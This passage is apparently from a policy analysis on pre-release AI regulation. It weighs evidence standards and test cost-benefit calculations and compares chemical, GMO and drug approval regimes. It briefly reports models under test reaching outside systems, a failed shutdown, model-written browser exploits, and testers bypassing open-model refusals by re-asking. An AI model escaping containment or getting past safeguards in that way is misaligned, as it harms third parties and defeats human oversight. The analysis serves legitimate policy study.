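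The argument works well for jobs but much less well for crime, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), because an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether defenders gain as much from a new ability as attackers do. Software that finds flaws in other programs has been "superhuman" for years and free to download, and defenders made it one of their main tools. They also acknowledge that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites during the earlier transition to an internet full of viruses, and that some schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended today.

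The gap between ability and harm is narrower in computer security than in biology. To release a pathogen, a person has to obtain materials, use equipment and acquire manual skill, and a defender can intervene at each step. Breaking into a computer may take little more than working code. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, wrote working attacks on the Firefox web browser. It worked from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The attacks covered six releases of the browser and cost about $1,000 each.

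The best direct evidence for Premise 2 comes from cybersecurity, where a typical attack is costly but rarely kills anyone. The worst case is much worse in biology, but the best available trial there found that AI gave novices little help. A government may be wrong to wait for the same kind of evidence in biology before acting, but it cannot claim to have that evidence now.

### How long a lead lasts

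Premise 3 depends on how quickly others obtain an ability once a leading company has it. The 2023 white paper could only cite cases such as the leak of LLaMA. Researchers now estimate the delay by taking the best open-weight model, finding the older closed model it matches (closed models run only on their developers' terms), and counting the months between their releases.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier in general ability by an average of four months since January. That lag equals 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Two months later AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the first public British estimate of the lag in hacking skills.

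| Estimate | Date | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The October estimate comes from different tests and a newer model, so the table does not show whether the cyber lag is still shrinking.

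The spread to open-weight models matters because nobody can recall published parameters, and users can strip out the safeguards. AISI's testers met a few refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, and got past them by asking again. Open models are also cheap to use. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Anthropic model and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's.

If open models catch up with Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, at the pace AISI measured, attackers could download a model with similar skills between August and November. AISI cautions that the past lag does not show whether open models will reproduce this jump. Even so, a few months is too short to write a law, so any duty meant to help during that time must already be in place. This is the strongest support for premise 3.

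Kapoor and Narayanan draw the opposite conclusion about restrictions from the same lag. If restrictions delay an ability's spread by only months, they argue, governments should focus on resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand and recover from attacks. They suggest measures that work no matter who built the model, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, paying people who find security flaws, and giving hospitals and small agencies the AI-assisted testing that technology companies already use.

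Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a ban on release would not fully contain new abilities. But defenders can use the months before an ability spreads only if they know it exists. A hospital cannot prepare for a new kind of attack that only the developer has seen, so resilience depends on somebody testing new models and sharing the results. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they rate voluntary evaluation before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. They object to licences, limits on open models and other controls that would have to grow stricter as abilities spread.

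### Harm before release

*AI as Normal Technology* also assumes that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than while companies develop it. The incidents of 2026 count against that assumption. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that models undergoing security tests had reached real systems outside the test environment. Some of the models broke into other organisations' websites and computers. The Israeli firm Irregular had overseen the tests in all four cases, as reported in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*.

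Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said that his staff had not set up the isolation correctly, that the models had not subverted any safeguards, and that the fix took less than a day. He has released few technical details. If he is right, these incidents show poor containment more than unexpected ability, and a rule on how to run tests safely would have prevented more harm than another evaluation. But his explanation covers only Irregular's tests. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the month's events, describes an OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government statistics portal in June and an automatic shutdown that failed on 20 September, leaving a model running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it.

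The public learned of these events late and in pieces. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four companies in late July, but they disclosed separately and Google went last. The Australian prime minister announced the June intrusion on 23 September. A regulator that relied on company announcements would have taken weeks to discover that four apparently separate problems had the same cause.

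None of these intrusions came close to the extreme harm that Shevlane and colleagues described. They do show that a duty triggered by release can come too late, because a model under test can cause damage before anyone has decided whether to release it. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, an analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Anthropic made a similar point about its own work, telling Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, as Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported. Duties to contain models, notify an authority of training and report incidents would apply before release.

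### Weak and strong precaution

Even if premises 2 and 3 are true, they do not justify a rule until somebody decides how much evidence a rule needs. The usual starting point is the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form.

The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that a lack of certainty is no excuse for failing to protect people. *A precautionary approach to artificial intelligence*, an opinion article in Gulf Times, traced the principle to the founding treaties of the European Union and added that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is no harm. The weak form is hard to dispute, and it answers the complaint that SB 1047 dealt with "entirely theoretical" harms. But it permits anything from a disclosure form to a ban, so it does not help a government choose between them.

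The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on those who want to carry out a possibly dangerous activity, who must show that it is safe before they go ahead. Some rules for new chemicals come close to this, and so did the 2023 pause letter, which called for systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Tests could hardly ever meet that standard, because they set only a lower bound on a model's abilities.

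The best-known objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that regulation creates its own risks, so a principle that forbids every unproven risk also forbids the regulation. An agency that holds back a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. Similarly, a rule that delays a model skilled at finding software flaws keeps it from attackers but also from the people who would have repaired those flaws. Anthropic faced this choice with Mythos Preview and gave defenders access first.

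Kapoor and Narayanan cite historical cases such as encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that a rule should need a stronger case if it responds to anticipated harm, burdens people who would not themselves cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Advance duties on developers meet the first two conditions at least in part, so by this standard they need a good justification. These duties vary greatly, though, and a test that delays a model by two weeks burdens the public far less than a refusal to license it.

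### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early, perhaps uselessly, and waiting until it may be too late. Capability surprise makes this choice harder because it shortens the time between the first clear evidence and the harm.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, argued that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses. The signatories included Narayanan and Sanmi Koyejo, senior author of the Stanford reanalysis of emergent abilities. The paper set four milestones: a list of the ways AI could cause harm, research on how much each risk exceeds that from existing technology, a list of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to circumstances.

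Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that requiring a high standard of proof can prevent people from gathering that proof. They argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to reveal, as when Microsoft published no account of why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and past records don't include disasters without precedent. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded.

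Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and criticise five of the 17 authors for not listing their ties to AI companies. The article later acknowledged that several had unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong, and people with no stake in the industry have defended the same standard.

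The most useful contribution by Casper and colleagues is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is also a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including registering frontier models whether or not the developer will release them, independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a model, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the US federal government only one, a government AI institute.

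The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Bommasani and colleagues reserved their high standard of evidence for highly committal policies, and also called for a registry of models, red teaming, incident reporting and monitoring after release. Casper and colleagues object that these proposals give regulators no particular role. This difference matters because a voluntary registry will omit the companies that most need watching.

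The distinction between process and substantive rules also makes some process rules look less burdensome than they are. Casper and colleagues call the cost of an unnecessary registration "practically negligible", which is fair for filling in a form. But an outside evaluation of dangerous abilities requires scarce experts and may delay a release, and the incidents at Irregular show that it can go badly wrong. A process rule can also become part of a substantive one, as when a developer must test a model and an authority then forbids its release. Casper and colleagues reply that if information leads to stricter laws, it will be because the information persuaded people.

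### When a test is worth its cost

A rough calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Testing a model pays if

p × d × a × H > C

Here p is the chance that the model has a hidden severe ability, d the chance that testing finds it, a the share of the harm that early action prevents, H the size of the harm, and C the cost of the test. C should also include any delay and the risk that the test itself causes damage.

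Take invented figures of 1 per cent for p, 0.5 for d, 0.6 for a and $10 billion for H. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6 × $10 billion, or $30 million, so a test that costs $10 million is easily worthwhile. If p is only 0.1 per cent, the benefit is $3 million and the same test is a waste. Changing the size of the harm matters just as much:

| Chance of a hidden ability (p) | Harm (H) | Expected benefit of testing |
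|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | $30 million |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $3 million |
| 0.1% | $200 billion | $60 million |
| 1% | $500 million | $1.5 million |

The third row uses a harm as large as those Shevlane and colleagues called extreme, and the last uses SB 1047's threshold for damage from a cyberattack. The strong precautionary principle in effect makes H unlimited, so any chance of harm justifies any cost. Critics who call the harms theoretical in effect set p at zero.

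The share a is close to zero if the test comes after a developer has published the model's parameters, or if the model does the damage during its own development. For a closed model, a depends on what defenders do in the months before an open model catches up, so spending on resilience also makes testing more valuable. The detection rate d should count only what a legal duty adds. If the developer would have found the ability 40 per cent of the time without a law, the law adds 10 percentage points, and the benefit in the first example falls from $30 million to $6 million. Premise 4, on whether developers do enough by themselves, can therefore change the estimated benefit by a factor of five.

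The same calculation applies to a licence. Suppose that giving an authority the power to refuse one would raise a from 0.6 to 0.9. The benefit would then rise to $45 million, so the licence is worth adding to the test only if it costs less than an extra $15 million per model. That limit applies to the average cost across all the models the licence delays, 99 in 100 of which have no hidden severe ability.

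Regulators do not need to know p exactly. They need only judge whether it is above or below the break-even value, which is one in 300 for a $10 million test with the other numbers unchanged. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued elsewhere that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence mean little because there are no past data to check them against. The chance that the next model has a specific dangerous ability is easier to estimate, because testers have examined many models and can record how often they were surprised.

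### How better forecasts change the choice

If researchers can forecast some abilities from continuous measures, a regulator need not treat every model alike. Suppose that a law covers ten new models. Two have a 1 per cent chance of a hidden severe ability and eight have a 0.1 per cent chance, but nobody can tell which are which. The average chance is 0.28 per cent, and the average benefit of a test is $8.4 million. At $10 million per test, the regulator should test none of them. A forecast that picks out the two risky models reverses that decision:

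| Policy | Expected benefit | Cost of tests | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all ten | $84 million | $100 million | −$16 million |
| Test none | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Test the two that the forecast picks out | $60 million | $20 million | +$40 million |

With these figures, the critics of emergence have a good case for excusing eight developers from testing, but not the other two. Without the forecast, testing would not be worthwhile. If tests cost only $2 million each, the forecast would not be needed to justify testing, because testing all ten developers would be worthwhile anyway. In that sense cheap tests can substitute for good forecasts, and a regulator with neither is in the weakest position.

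Forecasts can also be wrong, most likely when a developer uses a new training method. If the forecast flagged a safe model in place of a risky one, the two tests would still have a net benefit of $13 million, but the risky model would go untested. The regulator could guard against this by testing one of the eight supposedly safe models at random each year. That test would cost $10 million for an expected benefit of $3 million, but it is the only way to find out whether the forecast still works.

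## Rules for new chemicals and organisms as a precedent

Governments already regulate products whose properties are unknown when the rules first apply, such as a new molecule that no toxicologist has examined or a crop with a gene from another species. The laws usually require the maker to notify an authority, test the product or get approval before selling or releasing it. Some of these pre-market regimes are decades old, so their history shows how regulators dealt with missing evidence and what they did once they had it.

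### Notice without data in the United States

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, which covers most industrial chemicals in the United States. The U.S. Code section *Manufacturing and processing notices* requires a company to notify the agency at least 90 days before it starts to make a new chemical. This premanufacture notice includes the planned production volume, use, disposal and human exposure, and any existing test data.

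The company does not have to run tests before filing a notice. EPA's *Assessing Risk*, a web page archived in 2009, acknowledged that fewer than half of the notices included toxicity data. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, counted 67 per cent with no test data and 85 per cent with no health data. It added that the notice could require only data that the company held or could reasonably obtain. Such a rule gives a company a reason not to test, because it would have to include any bad result in the notice. Ball and Ramakrishnan saw the same incentive in AI rules that apply only once a developer finds a dangerous ability.

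When test data are missing, EPA's scientists predict a new molecule's effects from those of similar molecules, and use computer models to estimate how much of it will reach workers and rivers. This resembles forecasting an AI model's abilities from smaller models, and both methods are least reliable when the new product is unlike anything anyone has tested.

Until 2016, a manufacturer could begin producing a new chemical if EPA took no action within 90 days, although the agency blocked or restricted some chemicals every year, according to Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide*. Congress reversed this rule in the Lautenberg Act of 2016. According to EPA's *The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2016), the agency must now make an affirmative determination on a new chemical before manufacturing can begin.

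EPA can make five determinations about a new chemical. It may find that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, or that it is unlikely to. The other three apply when the chemical may present such a risk, when companies will make it in large amounts and many people will be exposed to it, or when the agency has too little information to judge. In those three cases EPA must issue an order that limits the chemical as far as necessary to protect people. *Public Law 114–182* (U.S. Congress, 2016) also lets the agency order new tests if it needs them to review a notice. A lack of evidence therefore leads to legal limits short of a ban. No AI law in force has an equivalent finding for insufficient information.

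TSCA also covers new uses of a known chemical. EPA can list a use as significant, and a company must then give 90 days' notice before starting it. An AI version would require notice before anyone gives a tested model tools or training that the tests did not cover, which would help with abilities added later (c). It would work better for changes companies make to their own products than for changes made by the public, because developers often do not know what their users have built.

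The 2016 change made reviews slower. *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that the agency has again exceeded its 90-day limit this year and had 571 submissions waiting on 1 June, down from 584 in January. Manufacturing Dive reports that trade groups have turned against the Lautenberg Act because of these delays and what they call inconsistent guidelines. In January, House Republicans published a draft bill that would make it harder for regulators to ask for more time (Borst, 2026, *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*). A Senate committee followed with its own draft in February.

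### "No data, no market" in the European Union

REACH, the EU chemicals law adopted in 2006, starts from the opposite rule. Its Article 5, headed "No data, no market", forbids companies to make or sell a substance that they have not registered where the law requires it. The duty to register begins at one tonne per company per year. Under guidance from the European Chemicals Agency, manufacturers and importers must collect or generate data, assess the risks themselves and recommend ways to control them.

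The European Union's *Annex VI* sets out the principle that each higher tonnage level of a substance adds data requirements to those for the levels below it. The table gives examples.

| Amount per year | Examples of the data added |
|---|---|
| 1 tonne | Skin irritation, short-term poisoning, effects on water fleas |
| 10 tonnes | A 28-day animal study, a first check for harm to reproduction |
| 100 tonnes | A 90-day animal study, harm to unborn young |
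| 1,000 tonnes | A fuller study of reproduction, in some cases a cancer study |

Tonnage is a crude trigger, since a few hundred kilograms of a very poisonous substance would escape registration. But unlike training compute, it measures how many people might be exposed, which is half of the risk. The closest AI equivalent of tonnage is the number of people who use a model or the compute they run it with, and lawmakers could require more tests as those grow. That would suit harms that increase with use, but it would miss a single attacker with a small budget.

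Registration is also easier to get than the slogan suggests. A company may start after three weeks unless ECHA objects, and by then the agency has checked only that the file is complete, not that the data are sound. It later examines a share of the files in more depth. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, wants broader data requirements and complains that ECHA withholds the names of companies that break the rules. REACH combines a duty to test with later spot checks, so a small authority can handle thousands of substances without delaying them all.

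### Harm that came to light late

The chemicals most in need of review were often the ones already in use. TSCA let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without any notice. One was PFOA, which DuPont had used since the early 1950s to make Teflon. It belongs to a large family of chemicals called PFAS, many of which hardly break down in nature.

EPA later accused DuPont of withholding evidence from 1981 that PFOA passes from pregnant women to their unborn children. DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability. In 2012 a panel of epidemiologists who had studied people living near one of the company's factories found probable links to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont had information that regulators lacked, so the case is closer to an undisclosed ability (e) than to an unforeseen one (a). TSCA already required companies to report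 evidence of substantial risk, but an agency can rarely enforce such a duty when only the company knows the evidence exists. Disclosure laws for AI, such as SB 53, have the same weakness unless outsiders can run tests or employees can safely report what they know.

DuPont's replacement for PFOA, known as GenX, went through the notice process. In a 2009 order, EPA allowed it on condition that the company capture or destroy 99 per cent of what its manufacture would release. In 2017 residents of Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that the chemical was in their drinking water. A factory upstream had been discharging it as a by-product of a different process, which the order did not cover. The equivalent for AI would be a rule on one named model that misses the same ability in another of the company's models. The case supports placing duties on the company as a whole.

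In 2016, forty years after passing TSCA, Congress amended it to address chemicals already on the market. The American Chemistry Council's *2016 Amendments to TSCA*, an industry summary, said the law would require a risk-based review of all chemicals in commerce "for the first time". A history of the law by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2025) includes *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, the 1991 case in which judges threw out most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, a proven cause of cancer. A regulator may need far more evidence to remove a widely used product than it would have needed to keep that product off the market.

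AI laws make a similar exception for existing models. As adopted, the EU AI Act gave developers of models on the market before August 2025 two more years to comply. The exception matters less for AI than it did for chemicals, because companies replace their best models within a year or so, whereas PFOA stayed in production for half a century. But people can go on running and improving models with published parameters indefinitely.

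### Containment before knowledge

Biologists faced a similar uncertainty in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different species. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that might live in the human gut. Nobody had shown that such bacteria would be dangerous. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could restart.

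They agreed to match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Containment could be physical, using cabinets, sealed rooms and air filters, or biological, using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Both kinds protect people whatever the new organism turns out to do, so the scientists did not need to settle how dangerous it was. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this approach into guidelines in 1976, with four levels of physical containment. It banned a few kinds of work, including releasing modified organisms into the environment.

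The rules loosened within a few years. In one experiment, researchers put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into weakened bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus. NIH relaxed its guidelines from the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little special review. It could act quickly because it could revise its own guidelines without a new law. The government has since become more cautious about a narrow class of experiments. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federally funded "gain-of-function" research judged dangerous until a new policy was ready. Such research makes pathogens more harmful or easier to spread.

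Asilomar, which advocates of an AI pause often cite, supports less than they ask for. Berg's group named particular experiments and lifted most of its moratorium after seven months, in favour of containment, whereas the 2023 pause letter covered all training beyond GPT-4. Recombinant DNA research was also a small field, and one public funder, the NIH, could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing money. AI companies pay for their own research and compete for customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have paused some work voluntarily, but no single body has that kind of leverage over all AI companies.

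Containment itself carries over well to AI models. A developer can cut a model off from the internet during training and testing without knowing what it can do. Models have reached real systems from misconfigured tests because this was not done properly. NIH addressed the problem of improper containment by setting containment levels in advance and having a committee at each institution check them.

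The loosening of the rules for organisms is harder to copy for frontier AI models. Thousands of laboratories used the same weakened strain of bacterium, so evidence from one experiment helped them judge the next. A new frontier model differs from the last in size, data and training method, so a good safety record for one generation is weaker evidence about its successor.

### Organisms outside the laboratory

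Containment was no longer enough once companies wanted to plant modified crops. EU Directive 2001/18/EC requires an assessment of each organism's environmental risks before anyone releases it. The developer may then reduce containment and increase the scale of release one stage at a time, and only if the results of the previous stage support it. Consent to sell lasts at most ten years, and the seller has to monitor the organism throughout.

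AI companies have adopted a version of this voluntarily. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations first, and OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited group of customers. A small release helps to find undetected abilities (b), because real users try things that testers don't, but it can't reveal techniques that people invent later. A company that runs its own model can go back a step, but publishing the parameters is hard to reverse, like releasing a plant that spreads its own seed.

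A trial can cause such a release by accident. To learn whether a herbicide-tolerant grass was safe, regulators allowed a field trial in Oregon. In 2003 pollen from the trial reached plants up to 21 kilometres away. The developer, Scotts, agreed in 2007 to pay $500,000 over its handling of the trials, and the grass still grows wild in parts of the state.

Whether the EU's directive applies depends on the method used to make an organism. In 1986 the United States chose instead to judge the product, under laws it already had. The Department of Agriculture deals with plant pests, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with food, and EPA with pesticides. EPA also treats some modified microbes as new chemicals under TSCA. A rule about products still needs a trigger, and the Department of Agriculture's was the use of material from a plant pest. In 2011 the department decided that it had no authority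 over a herbicide-tolerant bluegrass, also from Scotts, because the company had used no such material and had shot the genes in with a "gene gun". The department did regulate other plants with the same sort of trait. A 2020 rule would have made the trait the trigger instead, but a federal court struck it down in December 2024. Developers of AI models could similarly avoid a compute threshold by reaching the same ability with a method the rule does not count.

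In 2026 the EU moved towards the American view. Its top court had ruled in 2018 that newer techniques such as gene editing fell under the 2001 directive, but on 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a regulation that eases the rules for some plants made with them. Plants are exempt from the strict rules once an authority has verified that their genetic changes are limited in number and type and could also be produced by ordinary breeding (Fresh Produce Consortium, *European Parliament Approves New Genomic Techniques*, 2026). Plants with more complex changes stay under the strict rules (Wikifarmer, *EU adopts new genomic technique rules, splitting gene-edited plants into two categories*, 2026). The act was due to be published after signature (Council of the EU, 2026). Campaign groups call it backdoor deregulation (AgNavigator, *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules*, 2026).

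This is the clearest example of regulators replacing a trigger based on method with one based on the product, and the switch took 25 years. Regulators could do this because a laboratory can read a plant's genome, count the changes and compare them with those from conventional breeding, which has a long record of use. Nobody can yet read a model's abilities from its parameters, so basing AI rules on abilities instead of compute depends on better tests in each field.

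### Drug approval and whether AI fits it

People who propose an approval system for AI usually have medicines in mind. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that favours approval for frontier models, retells how the American system began. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The drug was dissolved in a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, which could go on sale if the FDA did not object within 60 days. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, a 1962 law required proof that a drug works and a positive decision by the agency. Lawmakers made a similar change to the rules for new chemicals, which had also first allowed sale unless the regulator objected.

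Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell asked in their 2024 paper "An FDA for AI?" whether approval regulation would work for frontier models. They define it as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. *Certified Safe* draws on their account of why it works for drugs. A regulator sets a higher bar than a company would set for itself, so companies test more. Because profits depend on a stream of new products, a company that cheats on one application puts all its later ones at risk.

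*Certified Safe* applies this second reason to AI, where a new model soon overtakes the last, and contrasts AI with aviation. Boeing needs approval for new designs less often than AI developers would, and the report suggests this may help explain why Boeing tried to evade the rules when certifying the 737 MAX.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions hold for AI. A model keeps changing and other firms build on it, so it is hard to say what the product is. Harm could spread from one system to others, and responsibility is divided among many companies. Above all, drug regulators rely on "large samples and well-defined risks". The FDA can use a century of records on side effects to estimate how likely a drug is to damage the heart, but nobody has comparable records for models. Regulators may also assume that the worst harm so far is the worst there can be, which *Certified Safe* calls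 the "Lucretius problem".

*Certified Safe* accepts most of this but still prefers approval, with the decision spread over a model's development. Like Shevlane and colleagues, it asks for a forecast of the model's abilities before training and tests at checkpoints during it, but a regulator would have to approve both the training and the release. The forecast would let the regulator measure capability surprise, and a surprising result at a checkpoint would show how unpredictable the run was. Meanwhile, the regulator and developer would agree on a list of requirements, and the developer would have to show that the finished model met each one. But the report concedes that nobody knows how to write a complete list of requirements, or how to design experiments that would reliably show that a model meets them. It calls both challenges "deep", and they are the core of Carpenter and Ezell's objection.

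Other supporters reply that evidence appears only when somebody demands it. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies find out. History supports part of this. A simple toxicity test would have caught the poisonous drug sold in 1937, but the law did not require the company to run one. Randomised trials, however, had existed for more than a decade when Congress began to require proof that drugs work, so that law spread a method researchers already had. For AI, this suggests requiring the tests that exist now, and requiring approval once testers agree on what counts as a pass.

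Cybersecurity may be the first field to reach that point. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) agrees that a drug is a fixed compound and a model is not, but argues that hacking skill is "relatively objective" to test, because a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't. On this view, Trump's June order, with its classified cyber tests, created the basis for mandatory review but made the review voluntary. The argument is right about successful attacks, which an authority could use as grounds for refusing a release. A failed attempt is less informative, so the authority could not treat it as proof of safety.

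Since 2022, American law has let makers of medical devices, including software that learns, ask the FDA to approve a described set of later changes in advance. A similar rule would suit updates that an AI developer plans for its own model, but it would not cover scaffolding that others build.

### Delay, incumbents and discretion

Approval takes time, and AI develops quickly. *Certified Safe* reports that the FDA's median review of a new drug took 11 months in 2022, down from 32.5 months in 1980. AISI estimated that open-weight models match the hacking skills of leading closed models within four to seven months. A review as long as the FDA's would often end after a comparable model was free to download, and even TSCA's 90-day review would take up between two fifths and three quarters of that gap.

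TSCA shows the difficulty with short review deadlines. If silence counts as consent when the deadline passes, a busy agency approves products it has not examined; otherwise, the queue grows. The European Chemicals Agency's three-week check avoids both problems by deciding very little at that stage. For AI, this favours a short fixed wait and a power to block releases, rather than a licence for every model.

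Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment, because one model serves medicine, fraud detection, cyber defence and much else. The same breadth increases the harm a model could do, and the essay does not weigh this against the harm from delay. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) expects mandatory vetting to add little security while harming innovation and competition.

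Both have better support for their claims about incumbents. Large companies can pay for lawyers and survive a delay, and research cited in *Certified Safe* found that larger, older drug makers tend to get shorter reviews. The report treats this as a minor problem for AI because only the biggest projects would need approval, but that holds only while frontier training remains expensive.

An authority that can refuse permission can abuse that power. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fears that an AI version of the FDA would punish politically disfavoured companies. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls Trump's arrangement "de facto licensing" that is "voluntary" in name only, and says it runs in near-total secrecy without explicit authority from Congress. Drug companies can read the standards they must meet, but an AI developer cannot easily contest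 the result of a classified test.

Like the 2023 white paper, AI Now warns that the industry might capture the agency. In *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, it adds that companies might treat certification as a formality.

### What carries over

| Question | Chemicals | Modified organisms | Drugs | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must produce the evidence? | US: mainly EPA, which can order tests. EU: the company | The developer | The company | Mostly the developer, for covered models |
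| What triggers review? | US: a new substance or use. EU: one tonne a year | EU: the method, now partly the product. US: mixed | Any new drug | Training compute, company revenue or classified cyber tests |
| Do accepted tests exist? | Yes, for many kinds of harm | Partly | Yes | Partly for cyber, few elsewhere |
| Does the product change afterwards? | No, but its uses do | It reproduces and can crossbreed | No, but doctors find new uses | Yes, through training, tools and longer reasoning |
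| Can release be reversed? | Rarely, if it persists | Rarely, if it spreads | Largely, by recall | Yes if the developer hosts it, no if the parameters are public |
| How do rules loosen? | Exemptions for low volumes | Whole classes leave the strict rules | Shorter reviews, but approval stays | No settled method |

A hosted AI model is most like a drug, because the seller can withdraw it, while an open model is most like a living organism. A single set of rules for both would be too strict for hosted models or too lax for open ones, which is a reason to put the heaviest duties on developers who publish their models' parameters.

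Research exemptions are the feature least suited to AI. TSCA and REACH both exempt small amounts made for research, because a few grams in a laboratory can poison few people. An AI model, however, can attack a computer on the other side of the world while still in development. EPA's approach to modified microbes would suit AI better. A company that wants to test certain modified microbes outdoors must generally apply at least 60 days in advance, even if the trial is only for research, because EPA recognized that organisms that multiply can do harm even from a small release. A comparable rule for frontier developers would require them to show an authority how they will isolate a model before they run dangerous tests on it.

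The history of loosening also partly supports opponents of regulation. NIH and the EU both began by regulating a broad class of products, then loosened the rules for those that evidence showed to be safe. Scientists argued early on in both cases that the rules were too strict, but loosening them took NIH a few years and the EU 25. NIH could revise its own guidelines and studied the feared hazard directly, while the EU needed new legislation and political agreement among its members. An AI rule that started with all frontier models would need something like NIH's arrangement, with an agency able to drop duties without a new law, a budget for testing whether the feared abilities exist, and a date by which the agency must review the results. Without these, a rule adopted because the danger was unknown may stay in force after the danger is understood.
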